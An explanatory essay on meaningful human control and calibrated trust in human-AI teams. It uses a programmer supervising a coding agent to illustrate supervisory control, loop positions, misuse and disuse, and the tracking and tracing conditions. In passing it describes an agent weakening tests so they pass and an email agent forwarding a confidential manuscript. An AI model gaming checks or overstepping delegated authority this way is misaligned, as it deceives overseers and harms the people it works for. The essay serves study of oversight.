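# Meaningful human control over AI agents and calibrated trust in human-machine teams

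## What do control, trust and reliance mean when a person works with an AI agent?

Meaningful human control and calibrated trust are two standards for judging how people work with machines that act on their behalf. Human control is meaningful when it is strong enough that the system's behavior responds to human reasons and others can fairly hold some person responsible for it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers and psychologists who studied aircraft, ships and power stations, where a few people oversaw equipment that ran largely by itself. AI agents have since brought the same arrangement into ordinary office work. A person and an agent form a human-machine team when each one's work on a shared task depends on the other's, and both standards apply to that team.

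An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing and carrying out the actions itself, whereas a chatbot only returns text for somebody to use. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. In its example, an agent handles photos of receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and files the claim in the employer's system. If that system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

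*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the language model, H the harness (the surrounding software that supplies context, tools and rules), E the environment in which the actions take effect, and U the user or institution that delegates the authority. These parts vary independently, so a model's strength does not determine what credentials it holds or whether it has any authority to act. Someone who knows the model well can therefore still misjudge what the agent can do to a particular server.

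A person can check a single answer in full before it has any effect, but an agent's supervisor has to check a sequence of steps, the first of which have already taken effect. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs of the International AI Safety Report, said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that with a chatbot "the human is in the loop", whereas agents can "work on a problem for you for hours, days". Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being sound and the errors are independent, a task of fifty steps has about a 40% chance of containing at least one unsound step.

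In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a harder problem, which would remain even if every step looked fine. They imagine a research-group lead whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approves each message, she gains nothing by delegating the work. If she only checks the overall pattern occasionally, she may not discover a harm until many individually harmless messages have added up to it.

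### A programmer and a coding agent

For example, a programmer asks a coding agent to find and fix the fault that makes a web shop charge some customers twice. The agent reads the payment code, guesses at the cause, edits two files and runs the tests. Before each command, it stops and shows her what it is about to do and what her options are. Most of the commands are harmless, such as running a test or creating a folder, but one of them might delete customer records.

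Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works roughly like this in Manual mode, where it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Agents also do much of their work in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of an outside program by a model) on the company's public interface to software engineering.

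In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the person (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Manual mode, the previous default, is still easier to think about because every act of control in it is a visible yes or no.

It also makes the programmer both a user who wants the bug fixed and an overseer who is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes requests for approval as blurring the line between user and overseer. These roles can conflict, because a user in a hurry has a reason to press yes that an overseer does not have.

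### Supervisory control

Human-factors engineers call her job supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains it by analogy with running an office. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries of what happened. In the strict sense of the term, people set a computer's starting conditions, make occasional changes and receive information from it. The computer acts on the world, senses the effect and adjusts its own actions. The paper's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

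Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which fit the programmer without much strain.

- **Plan.** She decides what the agent should do and when it should stop. It may change the payment code, it must leave the customer database alone, and the job ends when the tests pass.
- **Teach.** She puts that plan into a form the machine can execute, by writing the request and setting the permission rules. (Sheridan and Hennessy call this step instructing.)
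- **Monitor.** She watches the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and makes small corrections. Here that means reading the prompts and skimming the output.
- **Intervene.** She breaks into the process to stop a task, start another or take over by hand. She refuses a command that would empty a table and types the right one herself.
- **Learn.** She takes from the episode whatever will improve the next plan. If the agent made a test pass by weakening the test, she forbids that next time.

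These functions repeat at different intervals. She monitors the agent most often, intervenes and gives it new instructions less often, and applies what she has learned to her planning least often.

A permission prompt helps with only two of the five parts of supervision, monitoring and intervening, and Baum and colleagues argue that supervision of an agent is weakest in these two. The more the machine does by itself, the less of its work a person can monitor without defeating the purpose of automating it, and people's attention drifts anyway. They conclude that most of the substance of supervision has to move to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

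The prompt also falls short of what Sheridan and Hennessy wanted from a well-designed system. They asked for the information a decision requires and no more, in the most understandable form, with alerts for conditions that may need attention and some indication of what each option would do. A prompt that looks much the same for a new folder as for a deletion does little to alert the programmer.

### In, on and off the loop

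A person is in the loop when the system needs her approval for each action, on the loop when she watches and can override it, and off the loop when she cannot intervene once it is running. These spatial terms leave the boundaries vague. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial wording with a causal test. Someone is in the loop if the process produces no decision without her contribution, and on the loop if it produces a decision by default that she can prevent or change.

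An older scale of automation levels counts the step from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment of machine authority, although this step determines whether the computer can act without a person's approval. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless she vetoes it within a limited time, so the action proceeds even if she doesn't respond.

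The test concerns only causes, so a mandatory sign-off is still a gate even if the person gives it without reading. Baum and Laux accept this. They treat the right causal position as typically necessary for effective oversight but never sufficient, because the person also needs the information, the capacity and the authority to use it.

One person can hold several positions at once. In their example of a self-driving car, the driver confirms each lane change (in the loop) and can override the choice of route (on the loop), while emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment. Claude Code's settings divide up in a similar way:

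| Setting | What happens by default | The programmer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Most edits and commands wait for her approval | In the loop |
| Plan | The agent proposes a plan and edits nothing until she approves it | In the loop for the plan as a whole |
| Accept edits | Edits in the working folder go through, most other commands wait | On the loop for edits, in the loop for most other commands |
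| Auto | A second model reviews actions and blocks risky ones | On the loop if she is watching, off it if she has gone to lunch |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs unchecked | The same, without the second model |

The last column is an interpretation, and the lunch break is hard to classify because whether someone is on the loop depends on where she is and how fast the agent works. No setting can determine either of these.

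In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agree almost unanimously that the current default is a human in the loop, who approves the system's actions. Many expect a shift to humans on the loop, who supervise the system and can stop it. A participant who spoke about the energy industry described building confidence in a system and then deciding how to "incrementally release the human". The law can prevent this shift. A participant from defence surveillance works under national rules that require human responsibility for lethal decisions, however capable the system becomes.

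Usage data from coding agents show the same shift. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this figure had passed 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the rest at the start, and the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments.

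### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

In these accounts, confidence leads people to loosen control, so it needs a definition. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Earlier definitions had treated trust as a belief, an intention or an action. Lee and See distinguish these using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

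For the programmer, the chain might start with the belief that the agent has handled her last twenty bugs well. That belief supports an attitude, trust, which inclines her to form the intention to let the agent run the database update. The behaviour is pressing yes. Other factors can intervene at every link, including her workload, her confidence in her own skill and the time left before a deadline.

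A person can trust an agent without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Similarly, a programmer who spots a misspelt variable corrects it herself because describing the problem to the agent would take longer, not because she trusts the agent any less.

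A person can also rely on an agent without trusting it. Sheridan and Hennessy list several reasons why operators step in too seldom, one of which is that an operator who cannot cope with the situation may wish to avoid responsibility. Suppose the fault is in a module written in a language the programmer cannot read, and the shop reopens in an hour. She doubts the agent's fix but approves it because she has no better option.

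A log of approvals would show that the doubtful programmer relied on the agent and the one with the misspelt variable did not, even though the second trusts it more. Researchers therefore have to measure trust separately from behaviour. Problems of trust and reliance also need different remedies. Evidence that the agent is reliable would not change the behaviour of someone who skipped it to save time. Nor would it help to warn someone who is stuck and already doubts the agent that it is unreliable.

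### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways that reliance on automation can go wrong, and the field still uses their terms. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

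False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, and a filter flags every dangerous command along with 5 percent of the harmless ones. The programmer sees about 51 warnings per thousand commands, about 50 of them false. She will probably start to ignore the filter or switch it off.

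A person who turns off a coding agent's permission prompts can be disusing the safeguard and misusing the agent at the same time. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either run the agent with permission checks bypassed or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of them were surely right to do so, on a throwaway project with nothing to lose. Whether reliance counts as misuse depends on what the system can do in the case at hand, so it matters both how well a person's trust matches the system's overall capability (calibration) and how finely the person adjusts that trust from case to case (resolution).

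Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for the mistake designers and managers make when they automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest. An example is a programmer whose only remaining task is to approve an AI agent's actions.

### Why control and trust belong together

The programmer has formal control because the agent cannot run the command without her approval. Yet Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its actual trustworthiness, and that they intervene too rarely partly because the system has always done well in the past. Zhu and Cai consider it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The button alone also does not satisfy the two conditions in the leading philosophical account of meaningful control. The first, tracking, requires that the system's behaviour would change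 if the relevant human reasons changed. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome leads back to a person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

Anthropic's figures are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Most single commands are probably safe, so careful reviewers would also approve most of them, and a plan gives people more to disagree with. Users clearly can say no when they see something to object to. But a programmer who has come to expect nothing objectionable in a prompt has little reason to use her right to stop the agent, even though she still has the same right as on her first day.

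Too little trust also defeats the purpose of using an agent. An operator who doubts a reliable system spends much of the day checking its low-level functions, and past some point would rather do the work alone. The operator then still has full control over the agent but no longer uses it.

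## When is human control over an AI system meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. Wood (2026) credits it to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. In 2013, Moyes called on the British government to regulate such weapons and argued that efforts to ban them should centre on a "robust definition of meaningful human control over individual attacks". In a 2016 briefing paper, Roff and Moyes explained that the word "meaningful" mainly signalled that the concept still needed a collective definition, but they suggested what that definition should include. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* gives their list as predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, the opportunity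 for timely human action, and mechanisms for accountability.

Diplomats have argued about the wording ever since, while engineers and philosophers have applied the phrase to cars, surgical robots and hiring software. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies the concept to AI in general and divides it into human control over the system and accountability for what the system does.

The older idea of a human "in the loop" was too weak to define meaningful control, because a person can be in the loop and control very little. The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. This person is in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test if no missile launches without the push.

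Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why pushing a button is not enough for meaningful control. The person may influence one part of the process while the morally important part happens elsewhere, or may lack the information and options to do anything else. Even someone who acts deliberately may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a rule that simply held the button-pusher responsible would be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

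### Responsibility gaps

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a system causes harm and nobody involved meets the conditions for being responsible for it. In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons create such a gap. If a weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime, the programmers did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Since the ethics of war require that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths, Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

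In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses a hiring case in which the gap takes several forms. Herbert, who makes a company's hiring decisions, rejects an applicant named April because accredited software recommended it. The software is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons and Herbert has good grounds to believe it is sound. Although the decision was formally his alone, he is not accountable, in the sense of being a fair target for blame, because he could not have known about the bias. He is not answerable, because he can report the recommendation but cannot justify it. The discrimination is also not attributable to him, because it expresses no value he holds.

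Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory does not depend on settling that dispute, because it aims to get people to design systems in which somebody is clearly responsible.

### Guidance control

The theory starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of the kind of control that makes a person morally responsible for an action. The account concerns people acting without machines, and it is compatibilist, which means that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. This makes it easier to extend to machines than an account that requires a special human power to escape causes. On their account, responsibility requires only the right sort of causal process, and part of that process can run through a machine.

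Fischer and Ravizza call the right sort of control guidance control, and they give two conditions for it. One is reasons-responsiveness, which means that the mechanism that leads to the action must be able to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and to act on them, across a wide enough range of circumstances. If an agoraphobic sees someone in the street in need of rescue, she may fully agree that she ought to go out and help but be unable to, because her mechanism recognises the reason without responding to it.

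The other condition is ownership, meaning that the mechanism must be the person's own. People take ownership of how they decide when they see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random mechanism, so they cannot blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite well but does not own the mechanism, because somebody else installed it.

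Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which a person acts. They base this on theories that the mind extends into tools, but the step seems plausible without them, since a general already acts through staff officers and radios. The mechanism now includes the operators, the software and the interface between them, and both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions apply to the whole mechanism.

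### Tracking

Reasons-responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make more exact by borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They illustrate the theory with a tennis match. A viewer watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final leaves to get coffee and comes back to see Federer win. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final. When play resumes, Federer wins that year's final too. The viewer's belief that Federer is champion is true and justified, yet few people would call it knowledge, because the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

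Nozick therefore adds two conditions to the requirements that a proposition P is true and that the person believes it:

- If P were false, the person would not believe P.
- If P were true, the person would believe P.

These conditions can be written ¬P □→ ¬B(P) and P □→ B(P), where B(P) means "the person believes P" and □→ means "if it were so that … it would be so that …". The second adds the requirement that the person would also believe P in slightly different situations where P is still true.

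A system under meaningful control has to respond to both facts and reasons. If a drone reports that no children are near the target, it must be able to detect and report them if they were there. Its behaviour must also change if the relevant people have strong grounds for changing the plan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise the condition as being "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate the person from the effect. They accept a system that works with probabilities if it responds reliably enough for its purpose, so somebody has to decide how reliable is enough.

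One of their examples is an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and was very accurate on new photographs. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Measuring its accuracy on similar photographs would not have revealed this. To find out whether a system tracks the right thing, someone has to change that thing, keep the rest the same, and see whether the output changes.

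The condition requires a system to track human reasons but doesn't specify whose. An automated car should follow traffic law even when its driver would prefer otherwise, and it then tracks the reasons of legislators. The reasons can also be bad. Suppose a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants for the commander's reasons. Control of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

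Engineers can also improve tracking by removing the situations a machine handles badly, without making the machine itself more capable. A city with separate lanes for cars and cyclists could use automated cars that cannot handle cyclists. Similarly, engineers can give a coding agent a copy of the customer database to work on, so that its mistakes don't damage the original.

### Tracing

Ownership becomes the tracing condition. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to respond to reasons at that moment, but she is still responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Her responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person.

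With autonomous systems, responsibility can be traced to many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot ought to check whether the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency. But no pilot can inspect everything, so pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics to do their jobs properly. If a pilot is locked into a bad situation through no personal fault, responsibility may lie with those people. Designers must also not make the pilot's checks impossible or needlessly hard.

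The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

A responsibility gap opens when different people meet the two demands. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that moral decisions about its use belong to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Everybody acts in good faith, but the weapon is still outside meaningful human control. Assigning the commanders formal responsibility would not close the gap, since they would still misunderstand the weapon. Tracing is partly meant to prevent harm, because a person who has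 both kinds of understanding can act before the harm occurs.

### Proximal and distal reasons

A person usually has several reasons for one action, and these can conflict. A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work the next day. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering such reasons on a proximity scale. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes this as a key step in applying the theory to cars. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the behaviour, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more general and usually formed earlier, such as the plan to get home safely. Laws and social norms are more distal still, and belong to legislators or to society as a whole.

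The scale helps explain a fatal crash in 2016, in which a car in autonomous mode failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. The car responded to its driver's proximal reasons, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. It failed to respond to his distal reason for being in it, which was to arrive safely, because it neither detected the truck nor slowed down when he stopped paying attention. On this analysis, a more automated car could have been under more human control.

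Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also suggest that when reasons conflict, the system should act on the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel of her automated car because she is a little technophobic. The car lets her drive until she fails to slow down for an obstruction, then takes over because her desire to steer conflicts with her wish to get home. They offer this as one possible policy. Another might put the driver's freedom first, and reasonable people can disagree about which is better.

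### Does the coding agent pass?

The programmer from the web shop asked her agent to stop the software from charging customers twice. Her proximal reason was to make the tests pass, and her distal reason was that customers should pay only once. An agent that weakens the tests to make them pass responds to her proximal reason but ignores her distal one. It resembles the classifier that learned about snow, and a long run of passing tests would not reveal this failure.

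Suppose the agent proposes a command that empties a database table, which could hold either invented test data or real customer records. An agent that would propose the command in both cases does not track the difference. But the tracking condition applies to the whole system, including the programmer. The system still tracks her reasons if she would approve the command for the test data and refuse it for the customer records, but not if she would approve it in both cases.

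The high approval rate that Anthropic reports for permission prompts does not show whether users have meaningful control, because tracking depends on what those users would have done if asked to approve a harmful command.

Tracing gives a more mixed result. The programmer knows the payment code and knows that her employer will hold her responsible if records disappear. She may not know which credentials the agent holds or which database it is connected to. Engineers at the company that built the agent understand its general weaknesses but have never heard of her shop. If no one person has both kinds of understanding, her case resembles that of the weapon.

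Her inattention at the fortieth prompt doesn't necessarily excuse her. If she set up the session herself, knowing that she would stop reading after an hour, her responsibility traces back to that choice, as the drunk driver's does to the decision to drink. If her manager imposed the tool and the deadline and offered no training, the manager is also partly responsible.

### Four properties to design for

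Tracking and tracing are standards for judging a system, but they give engineers little guidance on what to build. In *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), a group of engineers, designers and philosophers that includes van den Hoven identified four properties that would help a system meet these standards.

The system needs an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car makers already specify the conditions in which an automated car can operate, such as types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which it ought to operate. For example, a coding agent may hold credentials that let it email every customer, but its instructions should forbid this. People disagree about morals, so the edges of this domain will stay blurred, and the group wants people to decide when to cross them. People can also decide not to use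 AI for the task at all.

People and machines also need *compatible representations* of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. A driver is in danger if they believe the car is steering while its software treats the driver as steering. The same mismatch occurs when a programmer thinks an agent is working on the test database but its settings point to the live one.

The third property concerns the balance between *ability, authority and responsibility*. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

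ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A manager who approves software's hiring recommendations without taking part in the assessment has full authority but little ability. The programmer has the authority to refuse any command, but she has almost no ability if a prompt shows her three hundred lines in a language she can't read. By this inequality, her employer can't fairly hold her responsible for the result. The employer would have to make the commands readable, give the job to somebody who can read them, or accept the responsibility itself.

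Finally, there should be *explicit links* between what the machine does and the human decisions behind it. The forward link requires people who make a morally weighty decision about the system to be aware of their responsibility when they make it. The backward link requires that an investigator can start from any consequence and readily find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition, which requires that a person with the right understanding exist, but not that they be easy to find. A log of approvals helps with the backward link but doesn't establish the forward one, because it records that the programmer pressed yes, not whether she understood what she was agreeing to.

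### Wood's thermostat

Wood thinks the theory provides solid philosophical grounding but denies that tracking is necessary for control. His counterexample is the thermostat in his office, which he has set to 72°F.

1. If tracking is necessary, no system that fails to respond to the relevant moral reasons is under meaningful human control.
2. The thermostat fails to respond to them. If a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and might fall ill in a cold room, that is a moral reason to turn up the heating, and the thermostat cannot register it.
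3. The thermostat is under its owner's meaningful control all the same.
4. Therefore tracking is not necessary.

To answer the objection that a thermostat is too simple to count as autonomous, Wood imagines a smart one that senses how warm its owner feels and learns to keep him comfortable. On the day a colleague visits, the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. The owner can change the settings only in the morning, and that morning he forgot about the colleague. Wood concludes that the owner had control and used it badly. He makes the same point about a man who fires a gun blindly into the air. The man cannot control where the bullets land, but he clearly controls the gun and uses it criminally.

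The best reply is to reject the second premise, at least for the simple thermostat, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to the person and the device together. If the owner remembers his colleague and turns the dial, the temperature responds to his moral reasons. Their theory does not require the thermostat itself to understand medicine.

The smart thermostat is a harder case. After the morning, nothing the owner learns can change the temperature, so the person and device together stop responding to new reasons. Wood can say that the owner's control in the morning was enough. This seems right for a thermostat, because little can happen in an afternoon that its owner couldn't have foreseen, but less so for an agent that works for hours on live systems, where the important reasons may only appear after it has started. The case therefore counts against requiring a machine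 to respond to reasons at every moment, but it doesn't show that an early decision is enough no matter how long the task runs or how much changes in the meantime.

The gun example suggests another weakness in the argument, in its third premise. Controlling a device differs from controlling its effects, and people who worry about autonomous systems mostly worry about the effects. Wood anticipates this objection and replies that if uncertain effects destroyed control, a gust of wind would destroy a marksman's control too. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only enough reliability for the purpose, which a marksman can have in a breeze but a man firing blindly into the air cannot. Wood then uses his view of control to defend weapons that nobody can override after launch.

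### When reasons favour no single action

Kozlovski accepts the framework but finds a gap in it. He argues that to track reasons, a system must identify the relevant ones, weigh them against each other and act on the result. But in many choices the weighing does not favor any one option, a problem he calls reasons underdetermination.

His standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but they aren't equally good either, because there is no common unit for comparing the two lives. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't.

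A machine faced with such a choice will still produce an output, but something other than the balance of reasons must determine it. Kozlovski imagines software that advises an officer on how to respond to soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. History offers precedents for both negotiation and harsh punishment. Designers could give every consideration a numerical weight and calculate the best response, but he regards this as absurd because no amount of data or computing power would reveal a best answer where none exists. The proximity scale has the same problem if it assigns each reason a score.

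Tracing also becomes harder. Suppose software recommends giving a donated organ to patient A when there are equally reasonable grounds for choosing patient B. A doctor who follows the recommendation has to explain why A received the organ, but she can't justify the trade-off because she neither made it nor saw it. "A is younger" is a reason in favour of A, but it doesn't explain why that reason outweighed everything that favoured B.

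A defender can reply that tracking requires that the system would act differently if the reasons were relevantly different, not that there be a single best answer. A system that avoids every option the reasons rule out and picks somehow among the rest can meet this requirement. Kozlovski allows that for questions of blame it may be enough to know that no clearly bad reason drove the decision. This reply works for tracking but does not answer his point about tracing, because somebody still has to take responsibility for the choice among the acceptable options.

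He mentions several ways to deal with this, without endorsing any. Designers could replace a vague criterion with a more precise one, although their choice of the precise version would be arbitrary. They could build systems that make no recommendation in such cases, but those systems would be much less useful if the cases are common. Or a person could commit to one option and so create a reason for it, as the philosopher Ruth Chang believes people do when they choose a career. This last idea is fairly practical for the coding agent. If it can fix the double charge with a quick patch or a slower rewrite of the whole payment module, and neither is plainly better, it can present both and let the programmer choose, which makes her responsible for explaining the decision.

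### Whose reasons count?

Kozlovski also discusses Herman Veluwenkamp, who finds the word "reasons" in the tracking condition ambiguous. It could mean motivating reasons, which are the considerations a person acts on, or normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one.

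Veluwenkamp argues that the system must track normative reasons rather than motivating ones. The theory gets its appeal from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, under which, for instance, a drug addict with an irresistible craving lacks control. The addict acts on his motivating reasons but cannot respond to the good reasons he has for stopping. Similarly, if the programmer mistakenly believes that a table holds test data, an agent that tracks her motivating reasons will empty it, whereas one that tracks her normative reasons will not.

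Kozlovski argues that a system can go too far in responding to people's reasons. Suppose a gambling addict tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he intends to lose his child's college fund. He has excellent reasons not to go, yet many people would hesitate to let the car refuse. The moral operational design domain offers a compromise in which designers can instruct the car to ignore the merits of the passenger's destination but still refuse to drive across a neighbour's flower bed.

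Veluwenkamp has a further argument, about which person the reasons belong to.

1. An account of meaningful human control should make it possible to tell who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking is supposed to help with this, because the person whose reasons the system follows is the one in control.
3. On some moral theories, normative reasons are the same for everybody. Classical utilitarians, for example, hold that everyone has reason to do whatever produces the most happiness.
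4. If those theories are right, the reasons a system tracks don't single anyone out, and tracking can't show who is responsible.

He considers three solutions and prefers to give up the second premise. Tracking would then be a test of how the system behaves, and tracing alone would identify the responsible person. The theory loses little by this change, because in the programmer's case the tracing condition already placed responsibility with whoever set up the session and understood what they were doing.

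### One phrase, several purposes

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that critics call the concept ill-defined, and Calvert finds that attempts to apply it have diverged. Part of the problem is that "meaningful" has several senses. It can describe the human, in which case a person with no medical training is unsuited to supervise software that reads X-rays. It can describe the control, in which case a driver lacks it if the car hands back the steering a second before impact. It can also refer to things that matter in life, such as what makes a good job candidate, which people may not want software to decide at all.

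The human in control could be the designer, the operator, a government or a member of the public. A cyclist at a junction normally has some control because she can make eye contact with a driver before crossing. She loses that control when the car drives itself, even if its passenger can stop it at any time. Two companies could therefore both promise meaningful human control and mean quite different things. The theory's defenders can reply that tracking and tracing apply to any of these people, as long as somebody states whose reasons are relevant and who is supposed to understand the system. That is a fair answer, but it means that a promise of "meaningful human control" is incomplete until those people are specified.

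It is hard to say when human control is meaningful without knowing what the control is for, and people want it for at least five purposes. For safety, a person should be involved wherever evidence shows that this reduces errors, and in some fast tasks there may be no such point. Dignity may require a human to make the final decision to kill, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Responsibility requires somebody who understands the system well enough to form a justified belief about what it will do. For consent and democratic participation, the people the system affects need ways to question its decisions. An institution that mainly wants public confidence may settle for the appearance of control.

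Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory mainly addresses responsibility, with some attention to safety. These two purposes can conflict in the programmer's case. If her employer wants safety above all, it should compare how many harmful commands get past her with how many get past a second model, and be prepared to take the approvals away from her if she does worse. If it wants somebody to be responsible, it needs a person who understands the agent and accepts the consequences of using it, though that person doesn't have to be the one approving its commands.

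## Can control be meaningful if nobody watches each action?

A person who is responsible for an agent but doesn't approve its commands has to exercise control before the agent starts or after it has acted. Baum and colleagues think that constant approval cancels the benefit of delegating and that later review can come too late. In their example, it comes too late for a research-group lead whose agent sorts her mail, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines requests.

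Suppose that in one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a reason that is sound on its own, such as a full slot or an unfamiliar name. Most of the people it turns away are her own students, who tend to ask at short notice. She considers supervising them a central duty and would have objected to the pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single refusal. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents, each with a plausible reason to see it. By the time she notices, confidential work is circulating widely.

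She can partly repair the first harm by seeing the students next week, but she cannot take back the manuscript. The dilemma is therefore most severe for actions that nobody can undo.

### The case for a decision close to each act

Many opponents of autonomous weapons want a human decision at or near each use of force. Human Rights Watch, as quoted by Wood, wrote in 2016 that "humans should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations". According to *Meaningful human command* (2023), the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly wants people involved both in targeting and in applying force, with enough supervision that they can intervene in time, and would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

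Part of the case is about error, since someone close to the act can notice what the planners could not have known, such as a bus that has just stopped beside the target. But some critics would object even to a machine that never made a mistake. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, notes that they consider it improper to delegate lethal judgment to any machine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds the worry about a responsibility gap in the decision to kill. Defenders of the weapons reply that if machines would kill fewer innocent people, those who want to restrict them must justify that morally. This reply addresses the worry about error but not the objection to delegation.

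The worry about error applies to any agent whose mistakes can't be undone, including one that handles mail. The objection to delegation applies only to decisions that people think one human owes another. A student might feel entitled to have her supervisor, not a program, decide whether to see her, but she probably wouldn't care whether a program created a folder.

### Limits set beforehand

Wood calls the demand for control over individual attacks a disguised ban. Such a demand would forbid anti-missile systems that armies already use, which often fire without a human in or on the loop. It could even forbid a simple weapon that scatters several warheads, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions when it opens.

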